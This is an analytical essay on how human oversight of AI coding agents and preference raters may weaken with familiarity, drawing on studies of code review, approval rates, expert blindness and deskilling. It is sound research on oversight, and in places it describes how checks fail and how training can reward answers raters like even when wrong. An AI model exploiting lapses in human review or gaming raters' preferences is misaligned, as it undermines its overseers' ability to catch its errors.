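The experiment and the approval rates provide little evidence about the effect of the model's way of writing. At a permission prompt, the user mainly judges a command, and `git reset --hard`, which can discard unsaved changes, looks the same whichever model proposes it. The prompt also looks much the same every time, so people may react to it less and less, which psychologists call habituation. Plans contain far more of the model's own prose, and users reject plans most often. This is evidence against the idea that a familiar way of writing makes people accept whatever they read, but it is weak because plans and commands differ in many other ways.

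### Experienced users interrupt more

Experienced users seem more attentive in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company analysed interactive Claude Code sessions of people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But users also interrupted the agent more as they gained experience, from 5% of turns among those with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's message and the point at which the agent stops.

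Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, with new users approving each action in advance and experienced ones letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting. This is plausible, and it would mean that some users who no longer read every command are still paying attention. But part of the increase in interruptions would occur even if attention stayed the same, because users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead.

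Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, users were supplying missing technical information or corrections, and in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had what they needed, or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic does not break these reasons down by user experience, so we don't know whether experienced users interrupted more often because they had noticed more mistakes.

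Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input from them. People who disliked the agent's work probably gave up long before their 750th session, which would leave a group that trusted it more from the start. Anthropic mentions the first possibility, and adds that Claude Code's default settings push new users towards approving each action.

People may also step in less because the models have improved. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. We would expect both changes if less supervision had become necessary.

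By the 750th session, a user has read a great deal of Claude's writing, but so much else has changed by then that researchers can't tell from the data what effect familiarity with its style has. They could test this by giving experienced users a model with the same track record but an unfamiliar style. If those users then checked more carefully and caught more errors, familiarity with the old style was probably one reason they had been missing them.

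How users check is also changing. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. When an agent has worked unsupervised for 45 minutes, the user may have hundreds of actions to review and will probably start with the agent's summary. The wording of that summary then matters more than it did when the user approved every command.

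### When less checking makes sense

Checking takes time, and a more reliable agent gives the engineer less in return for it. Leaving aside false alarms and the time needed for repairs, a check is worth doing if:

p × h × L > C

Here p is the probability that the work is faulty, h is the probability that the check finds the fault, L is the time lost if the fault gets through, and C is the time the check takes. With invented numbers, the engineer's choices might look like this:

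| Check | p | h | L | Time saved on average | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review in week 1 | 10% | 80% | 3 hours | 14.4 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Full review after the agent improves | 4% | 80% | 3 hours | 5.8 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Quick review after the agent improves | 4% | 20% | 3 hours | 1.4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Full review of a risky database change | 4% | 80% | 40 hours | 76.8 minutes | 10 minutes |

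In week one, the full review is worth the time. Once the agent has improved, a full review of ordinary work takes more time than it saves, while a one-minute review is still just worthwhile. Switching to the shorter review is reasonable, even though the engineer will miss a larger share of the faults. Doing the same for the database change would be a mistake, because an error there would do much more harm.

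A very weak check may not be worth doing. Suppose that reading a permission prompt takes 10 seconds, that 1 command in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a dangerous command causes the loss of 100 hours of work. A user who catches 80% of dangerous commands saves an average of 29 seconds of work per prompt. A user who catches 5%, like the testers after 50 prompts, saves less than 2 seconds but spends 10 seconds reading. This supports Anthropic's argument that rules requiring people to approve every action can add work without making anyone safer. Checking may still be worthwhile if people read fewer prompts more carefully, which a team could arrange by asking only about commands that can't be undone, for example.

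People may not check most where the most is at stake. Anthropic's February study also covered customers who build their own agents on its models. Claude estimated that people were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. It tended to see human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. That is probably true, but it means that people may supervise an agent least on the tasks they would find hardest to check afterwards.

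The engineer also has to estimate p from experience, mostly from the faults that their own checks found. Suppose the agent keeps producing 10 faulty reports per hundred. An engineer who finds 80% of them sees eight. If the engineer's hit rate falls to 30%, they see three, and the agent seems much more reliable although it hasn't changed. Unless the missed faults surface later and someone traces them back to the reports, a shorter review now looks justified, and it will find even fewer faults. Distraction or tiredness could start this cycle, as could getting used to the agent's way of writing, if that makes the engineer miss errors.

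## What code review records show about reviewers of AI-written code

A pull request is a proposal to change a shared program. It includes a description and shows every line the change adds or removes. A reviewer reads it and can comment on particular lines, ask for changes or approve it. After approval, someone usually merges the change, which makes it part of the program.

Code reviews on the code-sharing site GitHub leave a public record, and coding agents now open many pull requests there. Researchers can use these records to follow the same reviewers for months, which they can't do in a laboratory session. The records show what reviewers did, but not how carefully they read the code.

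### More approvals and fewer comments

For *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu and colleagues used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that five coding agents opened between January and July 2025. They studied the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of them. These people wrote 11,429 reviews, with a median of 17 per person. The measure of exposure was a review's position in that person's own sequence. The researchers compared the earlier and later halves of each sequence, and also divided the sequences into tenths:

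| | Periods compared | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved | Halves | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that approved | First and last tenth | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | First and last tenth | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | First and last tenth | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | First and last tenth | 18.6 | 13.5 |
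| Median time from opening to review | Halves | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Comments on particular lines fell by 22% and the number of words by about 28%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest didn't change.

Each review was an approval, a request for changes or a plain comment, so an approval rate of 30% doesn't mean that reviewers turned down the other 70%. About 61% of the earliest reviews were plain comments. The approval rate also depends on how many rounds of review a pull request goes through. If the engineer comments twice and then approves, one review in three is an approval. If a better agent needs only one round of comments, one review in two is an approval, although the engineer approved every pull request in both cases.

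Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller over time. When the researchers modelled each reviewer's approvals using both experience and date, approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers and with date for 46%. However, experience and date increase together for every reviewer, and 17 reviews are too few to separate them well.

In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' pull requests in 30.7% of reviews and human-written ones in the same projects in 37.8%. By June, the rate for human-written pull requests had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' was about 10 points higher. Reviewers had not become more lenient towards human-written code, which is evidence against general tiredness as the main explanation for the rise in agents' approvals.

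But the same pattern would appear if the agents had improved, and all four agents that the researchers analysed separately received updates during 2025. Programmers may also have started giving routine changes to agents, leaving people with the changes that are harder to approve. The mix of reviewers may have differed between the two periods too, because only 26 people reviewed enough agent pull requests in both for the researchers to compare each person's earlier and later reviews.

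### What the fall in comments can tell us

The researchers offer three interpretations:

- Reviewers became less suspicious because the agents' record justified it.
- A growing backlog delayed reviews, and the pressure eventually led people to approve.
- Reviewers approved by reflex after many good experiences and inspected the code less.

They favour the third, mainly because approval rates and comments per review moved in opposite directions in the same reviewers. The rank correlation between the two changes was −0.556, where −1 would mean that a larger rise in approval rate always went with a larger fall in comments.

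Some of this correlation probably arises because reviewers usually write fewer comments when they approve a change. Suppose approvals average 0.3 comments and other reviews average 1.2. A reviewer whose approval rate rises from 30% to 40% would then drop from 0.93 comments per review to 0.84, even if they read just as carefully as before. Better code would also explain both the extra approvals and the missing comments, since reviewers would find fewer faults.

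We also can't learn much from the longer delay about how reviewers read the code. It includes the time a pull request spent waiting, so a review that came 13 hours after opening might have taken one minute or an hour. Yu and colleagues think that reviewers had longer queues but spent less time inspecting the code. The records are consistent with this, but they don't include inspection time.

Even if reviewers did become less careful, the agents' way of writing might not be the cause. The descriptions of these pull requests are partly in the agents' idioms, but reviewers mainly judge the code, and we don't know how many of them read the descriptions. Less than 2% of the reviews were of Claude Code's work, so the study provides almost no evidence about readers of Claudish.

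### The wording of the comments

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* examines what the reviewers wrote. It analyses the same 400 people and 11,429 reviews as the earlier paper, and Haoran Yu and Lifei Liu co-wrote both, so it is not an independent replication. The rise in approval it reports, from 30.5% to 36.6%, is the earlier result recalculated with each reviewer weighted equally.

The researchers expected inattentive reviewers to write less informative comments. They measured how varied and how predictable the words were, how often reviewers mentioned specific code, and how often reviewers asked a question or proposed an action. None of the four measures showed a significant trend across 10,104 comments. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last.

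Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but their comments were about as specific as before. This is some evidence against a general decline in care. However, a reviewer who has stopped reading closely may write no comments at all, and measuring the specificity of comments would not detect this.

A different method did find that reviewers' comments changed over time. A language model converted each comment into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. The average distance between a person's earlier and later comments was 0.444, compared with 0.330 when the researchers shuffled that person's comments at random. Reviewers changed in different directions, so the change did not appear in the overall averages.

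The paper interprets this as a gradual change in each reviewer's style, but a change of subject could also explain it. A project may work on its login page in March and its payment system in June, and comments about the two will differ even if the reviewer's style hasn't changed. Shuffling mixes the months together, so it doesn't rule out this explanation. The paper also found that the mix of topics shifted as reviewers gained experience.

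Approval tended to change before how often comments mentioned specific code, so changes in language did not give the early warning of reflexive approval that the researchers had hoped for. The paper concludes that the cleanest test would be the rate of defects found after merging.

### What a higher approval rate can hide

If p is the share of submissions that are faulty, the share that a reviewer approves is:

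A = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H)

The first part is sound work that the reviewer accepts, and the second is faulty work that gets through. Suppose that the engineer catches 80% of faulty pull requests (H = 0.80) and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones (F = 0.20). If 20% of submissions are faulty, the engineer approves 68%. If the agent improves until only 5% are faulty, the engineer approves 77% without having changed at all. A change in the engineer could have the same effect on approvals:

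| What happened | Faulty per 100 | H | F | Approved per 100 | Faulty and approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 68 | 4 |
| The agent improved | 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 77 | 1 |
| The engineer became more lenient, with the same d′ | 20 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 77 | 6 |
| The engineer overlooks more faults | 20 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 77 | 13 |

The approval rate is the same in the last three rows, but the number of faults that get through ranges from 1 to 13. The nine-point rise is between the two rises that Yu and colleagues found (about 7 points between halves and 14.5 between tenths), so an improvement of this size in the agents could have produced a similar rise.

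Agents and people also differ in how often their work is faulty. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found potential breaking changes, which can break other programs that depend on the code, in 3.45% of agents' patches and 7.40% of people's. If agents make fewer faults of this kind, reviewers have a reason to approve more of their work. But agents may get easier tasks, and a breaking change is only one kind of fault.

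Researchers need to know about escaped defects, meaning faults that reviewers approved and someone discovered later, to tell the rows of the table apart. A developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described one in an AI-written change, which fixed the original problem but would have damaged how people viewed their mail almost all of the time. "We only realized that after it got checked in", the developer said.

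A rise in escaped defects would be worrying, but the number can also fall while reviewers get worse at catching faults. If the share of faulty submissions fell from 20% to 5% and the share of those faults the engineer caught fell from 80% to 50%, escaped defects would still fall from 4 to 2.5 per hundred submissions. Researchers would therefore also have to estimate how many faults the engineer caught.

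If reviewers miss more errors over time, comparing agents' code with human-written code that the same people reviewed would help to identify the cause. Tiredness should make them miss more errors in both kinds of code, whereas growing trust in agents should mainly affect how they review the agents' code. Getting used to an agent's way of writing should also mainly affect how they review that agent's code, so the comparison would not separate this effect from that of trust.

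### What happened after approval

Several studies from 2026 follow code after approval. Among them, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has the longest record of changing review habits. It analyses 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at one software company, whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity with AI. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

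There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 and 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but the number of approvals without a comment doubled. At this company, the share of reviews with comments would have fallen even if nobody had become less willing to write them, because there was so much more to review.

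Reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests. We would expect more reverts if these silent approvals had let many more serious errors through. Programmers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written work.

This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that people review as well as before. Over the same period, the share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The automated reviewers may have caught what people missed, or left people with less to comment on. He and colleagues also point out that many defects never lead to a revert or quick fix, and that the company may have been more likely to label safer changes as AI-written.

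Reviewers at another company raised many objections to AI-written code. In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) studied a large technology company from April 2025 to April 2026. AI-generated changes received 1.39 times as many comments as human-written ones, and 1.92 times as many objections that the programmer had to resolve before submitting the code. The AI-generated changes were also larger, with a median of 89 changed lines against 33, which could explain part of the difference. Still, the objections clearly show that these reviewers were not approving everything by reflex.

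The company reverted AI-generated changes slightly less often than human-written ones (a median ratio of about 0.9), and the ratio stayed mostly below 1 while AI's share of the code more than doubled. But some faults don't lead to a revert. For example, AI-generated code more often copied data unnecessarily. Over the year, the computing used by functions written mostly by AI grew to 1.31 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 times for functions written mostly by people. A program that uses slightly more computing still works, so nobody may trace the increase back to the review.

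Agents' work looks worse when measured by follow-up fixes than by reverts. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) searched the more popular AIDev projects for later pull requests that repaired a specific earlier one. Within 30 days, 3.68% of merged agent pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of human ones. Within the same project, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

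Reviewers didn't necessarily miss these faults, since earlier research cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found no recorded human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests. The agents also wrote about 70% of the fixes to their own work, which may make it easy to repair small faults that people would otherwise have left alone.

The study also shows why the number of comments is a poor measure of how careful reviewers are. Among pull requests in the same project with the same number of files, one with ten times as much review activity had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix later. This is probably because difficult changes attract more discussion and contain more faults. A drop in comments could therefore mean either easier work or less careful review.

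Results differ between agents too. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, compared how often projects reverted commits (saved sets of changes) by agents and by people:

| Agent | Agent's commits reverted | Human commits reverted in the same projects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

Many of these commits did not go through a pull request, so we can't use them to judge how good the reviewers were. Khosravani and Mockus also found that a search limited to pull requests, like AIDev's, misses 79% of the projects where they detected Claude Code from its commits. Results about AIDev reviewers may therefore not apply to people who work with Claude Code directly.

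These studies compare agents with people or follow a whole company over time. None of them shows whether the same reviewer lets more faults through after 200 reviews than after ten.

Researchers could try to answer this by combining the AIDev reviews with the follow-up fixes. The 400 reviewers gave roughly 1,700 approvals in the first half of their reviews and 2,100 in the second. If about 4% of the approved changes later needed a fix, there would be around 70 fixes from the first half and 85 from the second. With so few fixes, researchers could reliably detect only a large change, such as a rise from 4% to about 6%. They would also have to account for any improvement in the agents.

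### Suspicion and labels

Programmers say they are wary of AI-written code. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written revisions without an explanation, even when the code had passed its automated checks. For changes that reorganise code, 146 people rated the AI version lower than the human one and 21 rated it higher. The difference between more and less experienced reviewers was not statistically significant.

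The survey answers don't match the AIDev records, in which reviewers came to approve agents' work more often than people's. The surveys asked different people at a later date, so both results could be accurate. But respondents may also have described how they think they should review rather than how they do, especially if a long queue makes it hard to review that way.

Some reviewers still struggle with the writing itself, so evidently not all of them have got used to it. In *Level Up!*, 34% of developers said they spent extra time understanding poorly explained pull requests at least half the time, and 42% said this had become more common since programmers began writing code with AI.

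Experiments suggest that knowing AI wrote the code doesn't make reviewers careless. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), each participant reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained deliberate bugs. The researchers randomly varied whether the author was junior or senior and whether the author had used AI. Seniority biased the participants' ratings, but the AI label did not. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 people as they reviewed code with or without a label saying that a language model had written it. They scrutinized the labeled code as closely as the unlabeled code, but spent more time on it.

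Before coding agents existed, Spadini and colleagues ran an experiment on how existing comments affect the next reviewer, and *Where AI Use Is Normalized* reuses two pieces of code from it. Researchers can measure missed bugs in such experiments because they know where the bugs are. But changing the label that says who wrote the code for one session only tests what reviewers believe about the author. It can't measure the effect of months of reading an agent's work.

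### Accepting code without understanding it

A reviewer who doesn't know what the code does can't easily tell whether a report on it is accurate. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand code that an agent wrote for them. Fifty-four computer science students built a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

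Each student then answered 12 questions about their own program while seeing only a few short extracts of it. The questions covered which functions the program contained and what would happen if a certain line changed. The students who used the agent had built more accurate programs in less time but scored much lower on these questions.

Among the agent's users, scores varied with how they had accepted its edits:

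| How they accepted edits | Users | Comprehension score | Score on an earlier skills test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked "Accept" for each file | 7 | 0.777 | 0.714 |
| Clicked "Accept All" | 20 | 0.664 | 0.669 |
| Rejected or changed edits by hand | 15 | 0.661 | 0.682 |
| Sent another prompt, which accepted the edits automatically | 6 | 0.615 | 0.603 |

Some students appear in more than one row. The students who accepted each file separately understood their programs best, but still scored below the chatbot group's average. They also knew more about web programming beforehand, which strongly predicted comprehension. With only six or seven people in the groups at either end, we can't tell how much reviewing each file contributed.

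The questions tested memory as well as understanding, so an engineer who can reopen the code during a review may do better than these students did. The students worked with the agent for at most 50 minutes, which is too short for a gradual loss of coding skill, so their low scores probably came from having the agent write the code.

How well a student's program worked was almost unrelated to how well the student understood it, once the researchers controlled for prior knowledge and the type of assistant. Students who used the agent rated their own understanding lower than those who used the chatbot did, but they still preferred the agent.

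## What expertise protects against, and what it hides

By week ten, the engineer has three kinds of experience that could affect a review. They have learned how software fails from years of programming, practiced finding faults by reviewing colleagues' code, and become familiar with the agent's writing over the ten weeks. Only this familiarity counts as adaptation, and it can grow without the other two. Someone in sales who reads an agent's reports every day may know exactly what "gated on" means and still be unable to judge whether a test is good.

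Most research on experts can't separate subject knowledge from practice, because experts usually have both, as a radiologist with 20 years in the job does. It also rarely involves people getting used to one author. It can still suggest which kinds of error experience helps people catch and which it might lead them to miss.

### Gorillas in scans and fingerprints

People often fail to notice something in plain view when they are concentrating on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be cancerous, and put a picture of a gorilla into a few of the slides. Of the 24 radiologists, 20 missed it. Expertise does not seem to be the cause, because novices did the same search and none of them noticed the gorilla, as Robson and Tangen (2023) point out in *The invisible 800-pound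 gorilla*. They also cite an experiment in which skilled basketball players were more likely than novices to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through a game. One explanation is that experts find the main task easier and have attention to spare.

Robson and Tangen found a case where experts did worse. They asked 40 professional fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to judge whether pairs of prints matched. In the sixth and last pair, one print contained an image of a gorilla. The gorilla was small and near the edge for half of the participants, while for the other half it covered almost the whole print and was blended in so that its outline looked like thicker ridges.

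| | Analysts who noticed | Novices who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Small gorilla | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Large gorilla | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The analysts spent about twice as long on that pair as the novices did (108 seconds against 55), and they judged 93% of all pairs correctly, compared with 69% for the novices. Robson and Tangen think the analysts missed the large gorilla because of their training. Analysts learn to ignore ridge thickness because ridges look thicker when a finger presses harder, which doesn't help identify whose finger it was.

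An engineer could learn to ignore parts of a report in the same way. Suppose the agent ends every report with five caveats, and for nine weeks none of them has mattered. In week ten, the fourth caveat is that the backup failed. The engineer, who has learned to treat the list as padding, might skip it and miss a failure that a newcomer reading the whole list might catch.

The fingerprint result, though, depends on including people who mentioned the gorilla only when the researchers asked about it. The difference is no longer significant if we count only those who mentioned it during the task. The analysts were also about 21 years older on average, and inattentional blindness can increase with age, although age should have made the small gorilla harder to notice too. The gorilla had no bearing on whether the prints matched, so missing it had no consequences for the analysts.

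### When a good answer hides a better one

Radiologists who notice one abnormality in an image can become less likely to notice others, according to the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine*. Similarly, a code reviewer who knows that an AI model often leaves out tests might notice a missing test, ask for it, and overlook a more serious error in the same code.

Chess experiments show how strong this kind of effect can be. In *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave strong players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One took five moves and used the smothered mate, a famous sequence that good players learn as children. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. The researchers asked for the shortest win and set no time limit. Every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who didn't find the three-move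 mate were shown the position again with one piece moved, so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players were shown only this second version.

| Players | Standard deviations above average | Found the short mate when the familiar one was possible | Found it when the familiar one was blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | more than 5 | 100% | |
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
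| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | | 0% |

All of the experts could find the short mate, but when the familiar one was also available, most of them performed like players about three standard deviations weaker, who would normally have almost no chance of beating them. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. The effect was smaller in more skilled players. Players who found the short mate searched no longer than those who missed it, typically 7 to 10 seconds in both groups. Bilalić and colleagues think the strongest players knew the rarer pattern better, so it came to mind in time.

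The players who failed believed that they had looked properly. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which players said they were searching for a shorter mate while their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the familiar one. When the researchers told players what they had missed, one insisted, "It is a different problem; it must be" (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014). So an engineer who sincerely says "I looked for other problems too" may not have looked very far.

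*The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) reports a more reassuring result. When the familiar move was good but second best, 8 of 17 experts and 8 of 17 novices chose it. In three other positions the familiar move was a blunder, and none of the experts chose it. Experts can evidently drop a familiar idea once they see that it is bad. But a chess player can see all the pieces, while a reviewer may have to open the log to see that an explanation in a report is bad.

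These studies compare people who already differed in skill, so they don't show that repetition causes the fixation. Luchins showed that it does in a 1942 experiment, which Bilalić and colleagues also describe. He gave people five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all solvable by the same method. Over 80% then kept using that method on puzzles that had a shorter solution. On a puzzle that only the shorter method could solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of a control group that had skipped the practice puzzles.

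Reading 200 similar reports seems closer to doing Luchins's practice puzzles than to becoming a grandmaster. If nearly every failed test in those reports turned out to be flaky, meaning it failed at random, the engineer may assume that the next failure is flaky too. That assumption would come from seeing the same kind of problem repeatedly, even if the agent wrote in plain English.

### Forgetting what it was like not to know

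Bilalić and colleagues also showed both chess solutions to 12 other experts and asked how many players would find the short one. The experts guessed that 59% of Candidate Masters would find it, but none did. The problem looked easy to the experts once they knew the answer. This is an example of the curse of knowledge, in which people find it hard to ignore what they know when they judge what others would think.

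Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, measured it with company reports. One group of students read about eight companies and predicted their earnings for 1980. Other students read the same reports, learned the actual earnings, and could win money by guessing the first group's average prediction. The researchers described their guesses like this:

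guess = w × (actual earnings) + (1 − w) × (first group's prediction)

A w of 0 means that people ignore what they know, as they should, and a w of 1 means that they assume everyone else knows it too. The guesses fell between the two. Learning the right answer after each guess didn't reduce the bias, though that comparison involved only 32 people. Trading with others in an experimental market cut the bias by about half.

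*Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006) includes a task that is more like reading a report. Students watched two almost identical pictures alternate on a screen and guessed what percentage of their classmates would spot the difference. The correct answer was 20%. Students guessed 30% when they had to look for the difference themselves and 58% when the instructions revealed it. If someone who assumes that everybody sees what they see would guess 100%, w is (58 − 20)/(100 − 20), or about 0.48. Students who spotted the difference without help guessed 63%, so finding it themselves didn't make them better judges of how hard it was.

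By analogy, an engineer who has learned to read the agent's reports will probably overestimate how clear they are to other people. This can let errors through indirectly. An engineer who finds the reports clear has no reason to ask for plainer ones, so a colleague who takes over for a week can't check them, and the team loses a second reader who might have caught what the engineer missed.

The engineer may also misremember the first week. Camerer and colleagues connect the curse of knowledge with hindsight bias, in which people overestimate what they knew before they learned the answer. Someone who now reads "verified red" without effort may think its meaning was always obvious, which would make it harder to notice how much they have adapted.

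The curse of knowledge doesn't affect every kind of knowledge equally. Loewenstein and colleagues note that knowing the answer to a trivia question often helps people predict how well others will do, because a surprising answer is a sign that few people know it. Vocabulary may work the same way, since an engineer who had to look up "gated on" may remember that it is jargon. Compressed grammar seems more like the picture puzzle, where the answer looks obvious once someone has seen it.

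People can also learn that knowledge is misleading them. In another of Loewenstein and colleagues' experiments, students could tie their earnings to one of two people's guesses about how many others had spotted the difference between the pictures. One guesser had been told the difference and the other hadn't. Choosing the informed guesser cost students 10 cents extra and earned them less. Once they began seeing the correct number after each round, the share who paid for the informed guesser fell from 32% to 19% over four rounds. An engineer could get similar feedback by watching a newcomer try to explain one of the agent's reports.

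### Losing the ability to check

An engineer who leaves the coding to an agent may also lose some of the knowledge needed for review, regardless of how the agent writes its reports.

Anthropic ran a randomised trial with 52 software engineers, most of them junior. They used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone used Trio to build two features, one group with an AI assistant and the other without, and then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 50% on average and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which came closest to testing review because they asked people to find and explain errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

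Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The 12 who relied on it to write or debug their code averaged less than 40%. Another 12 asked it to explain the code or asked only about concepts, and their groups averaged between 65% and 86%. But people chose their own approach, so better programmers may have asked more questions.

The trial shows people failing to learn something new, which is different from losing an old skill. It suggests that the skills the engineer built over ten years of programming are fairly safe, at least for ten weeks, but that the engineer may never properly learn a library that the agent introduced in week three. The engineer would then be poorly prepared to review code that uses it.

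Research on colonoscopy comes closer to testing lost skill. In this procedure, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI, before and after doctors started using it routinely. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez treats this as a signal that needs further testing, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed. For example, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

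A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
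| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did about as well after AI as before it. This trial has no control group either, and three of those doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall to about 23%. AI didn't improve their detection while they had it, so they may never have relied on it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even found some evidence in the other direction in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. Among the six doctors they studied, those who had trained with AI later did better on their own.

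The evidence for lost skill is therefore mixed. If the loss is real, it doesn't depend on getting used to a way of writing, because these systems mark places on a screen rather than write reports. An engineer who has lost skill should also miss more faults in code that a colleague describes in plain words, but one who has only got used to the agent's writing should not.

### Who should review the agent's work

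If a team has to choose between a strong programmer who has never used the agent and a weaker one who has read its reports for a year, the evidence favours the strong programmer. Greater skill protected chess players from fixation, and people are less prone to the Moses illusion in their own field. Sánchez writes that gaps in knowledge contribute to wrong diagnoses about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at the biases has had inconsistent results. General knowledge about AI isn't enough, since wrong advice from a model still misled doctors who had taken a course in AI literacy.

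Frequent users of AI are very good at recognising its writing, and a year of reading the agent's reports may have taught this reader which claims to distrust. But in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, experience with coding agents did not predict who resolved the silent defects. The strong programmer could also learn the agent's vocabulary within days, while the other reader might need years to become a strong programmer.

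These studies don't separate practice at reviewing from subject knowledge, so the effect of practice alone is harder to judge. The fingerprint analysts had both. They were much better than novices at the task they had trained for, but worse at noticing something they had learned to ignore in training.

Even a strong programmer may not have enough expertise to avoid missing errors. The chess Masters were four standard deviations above the average player, and 82% of them still missed the shorter checkmate.

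## Drift among the people whose ratings train the models

A paid rater's missed error can have wider effects than the one faulty report the engineer lets through, because the rating becomes training data and the next model may make the same kind of error more often. If raters miss more errors as they get used to a model's way of writing, the effect could build up from one model to the next.

That would take six steps:

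1. A model writes several answers to the same request.
2. A rater picks the best one, perhaps partly for its wording, and may overlook an error in it.
3. A separate program, the reward model, learns from thousands of these choices to predict which answers raters prefer.
4. Training pushes the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.
5. The raters judge the new model's answers, which contain more of the style they rewarded.
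6. The raters get used to that style, and this changes their next ratings.

Researchers have measured some of these steps much better than others:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Wording influences ratings | Good for a confident tone, weak for particular words |
| Training gives the model more of what raters like | Good, including cases where raters like wrong answers |
| The same group of raters judges the new model | Documented in an early project |
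| Raters change because they get used to the style | An early check found no general change, but it didn't test familiarity with the style |
| The changed ratings alter the next model | Only a mathematical argument |

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) sent raters large batches of paired summaries, trained models on their choices, and then sent out new batches that included the trained models' summaries. In about 14,700 of the 64,832 comparisons, at least one summary came from a model already trained by reinforcement learning using earlier ratings. The models also learned to write longer summaries, and their lead over human-written ones shrank by about five percentage points when the researchers controlled for length.

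### How a small preference could grow

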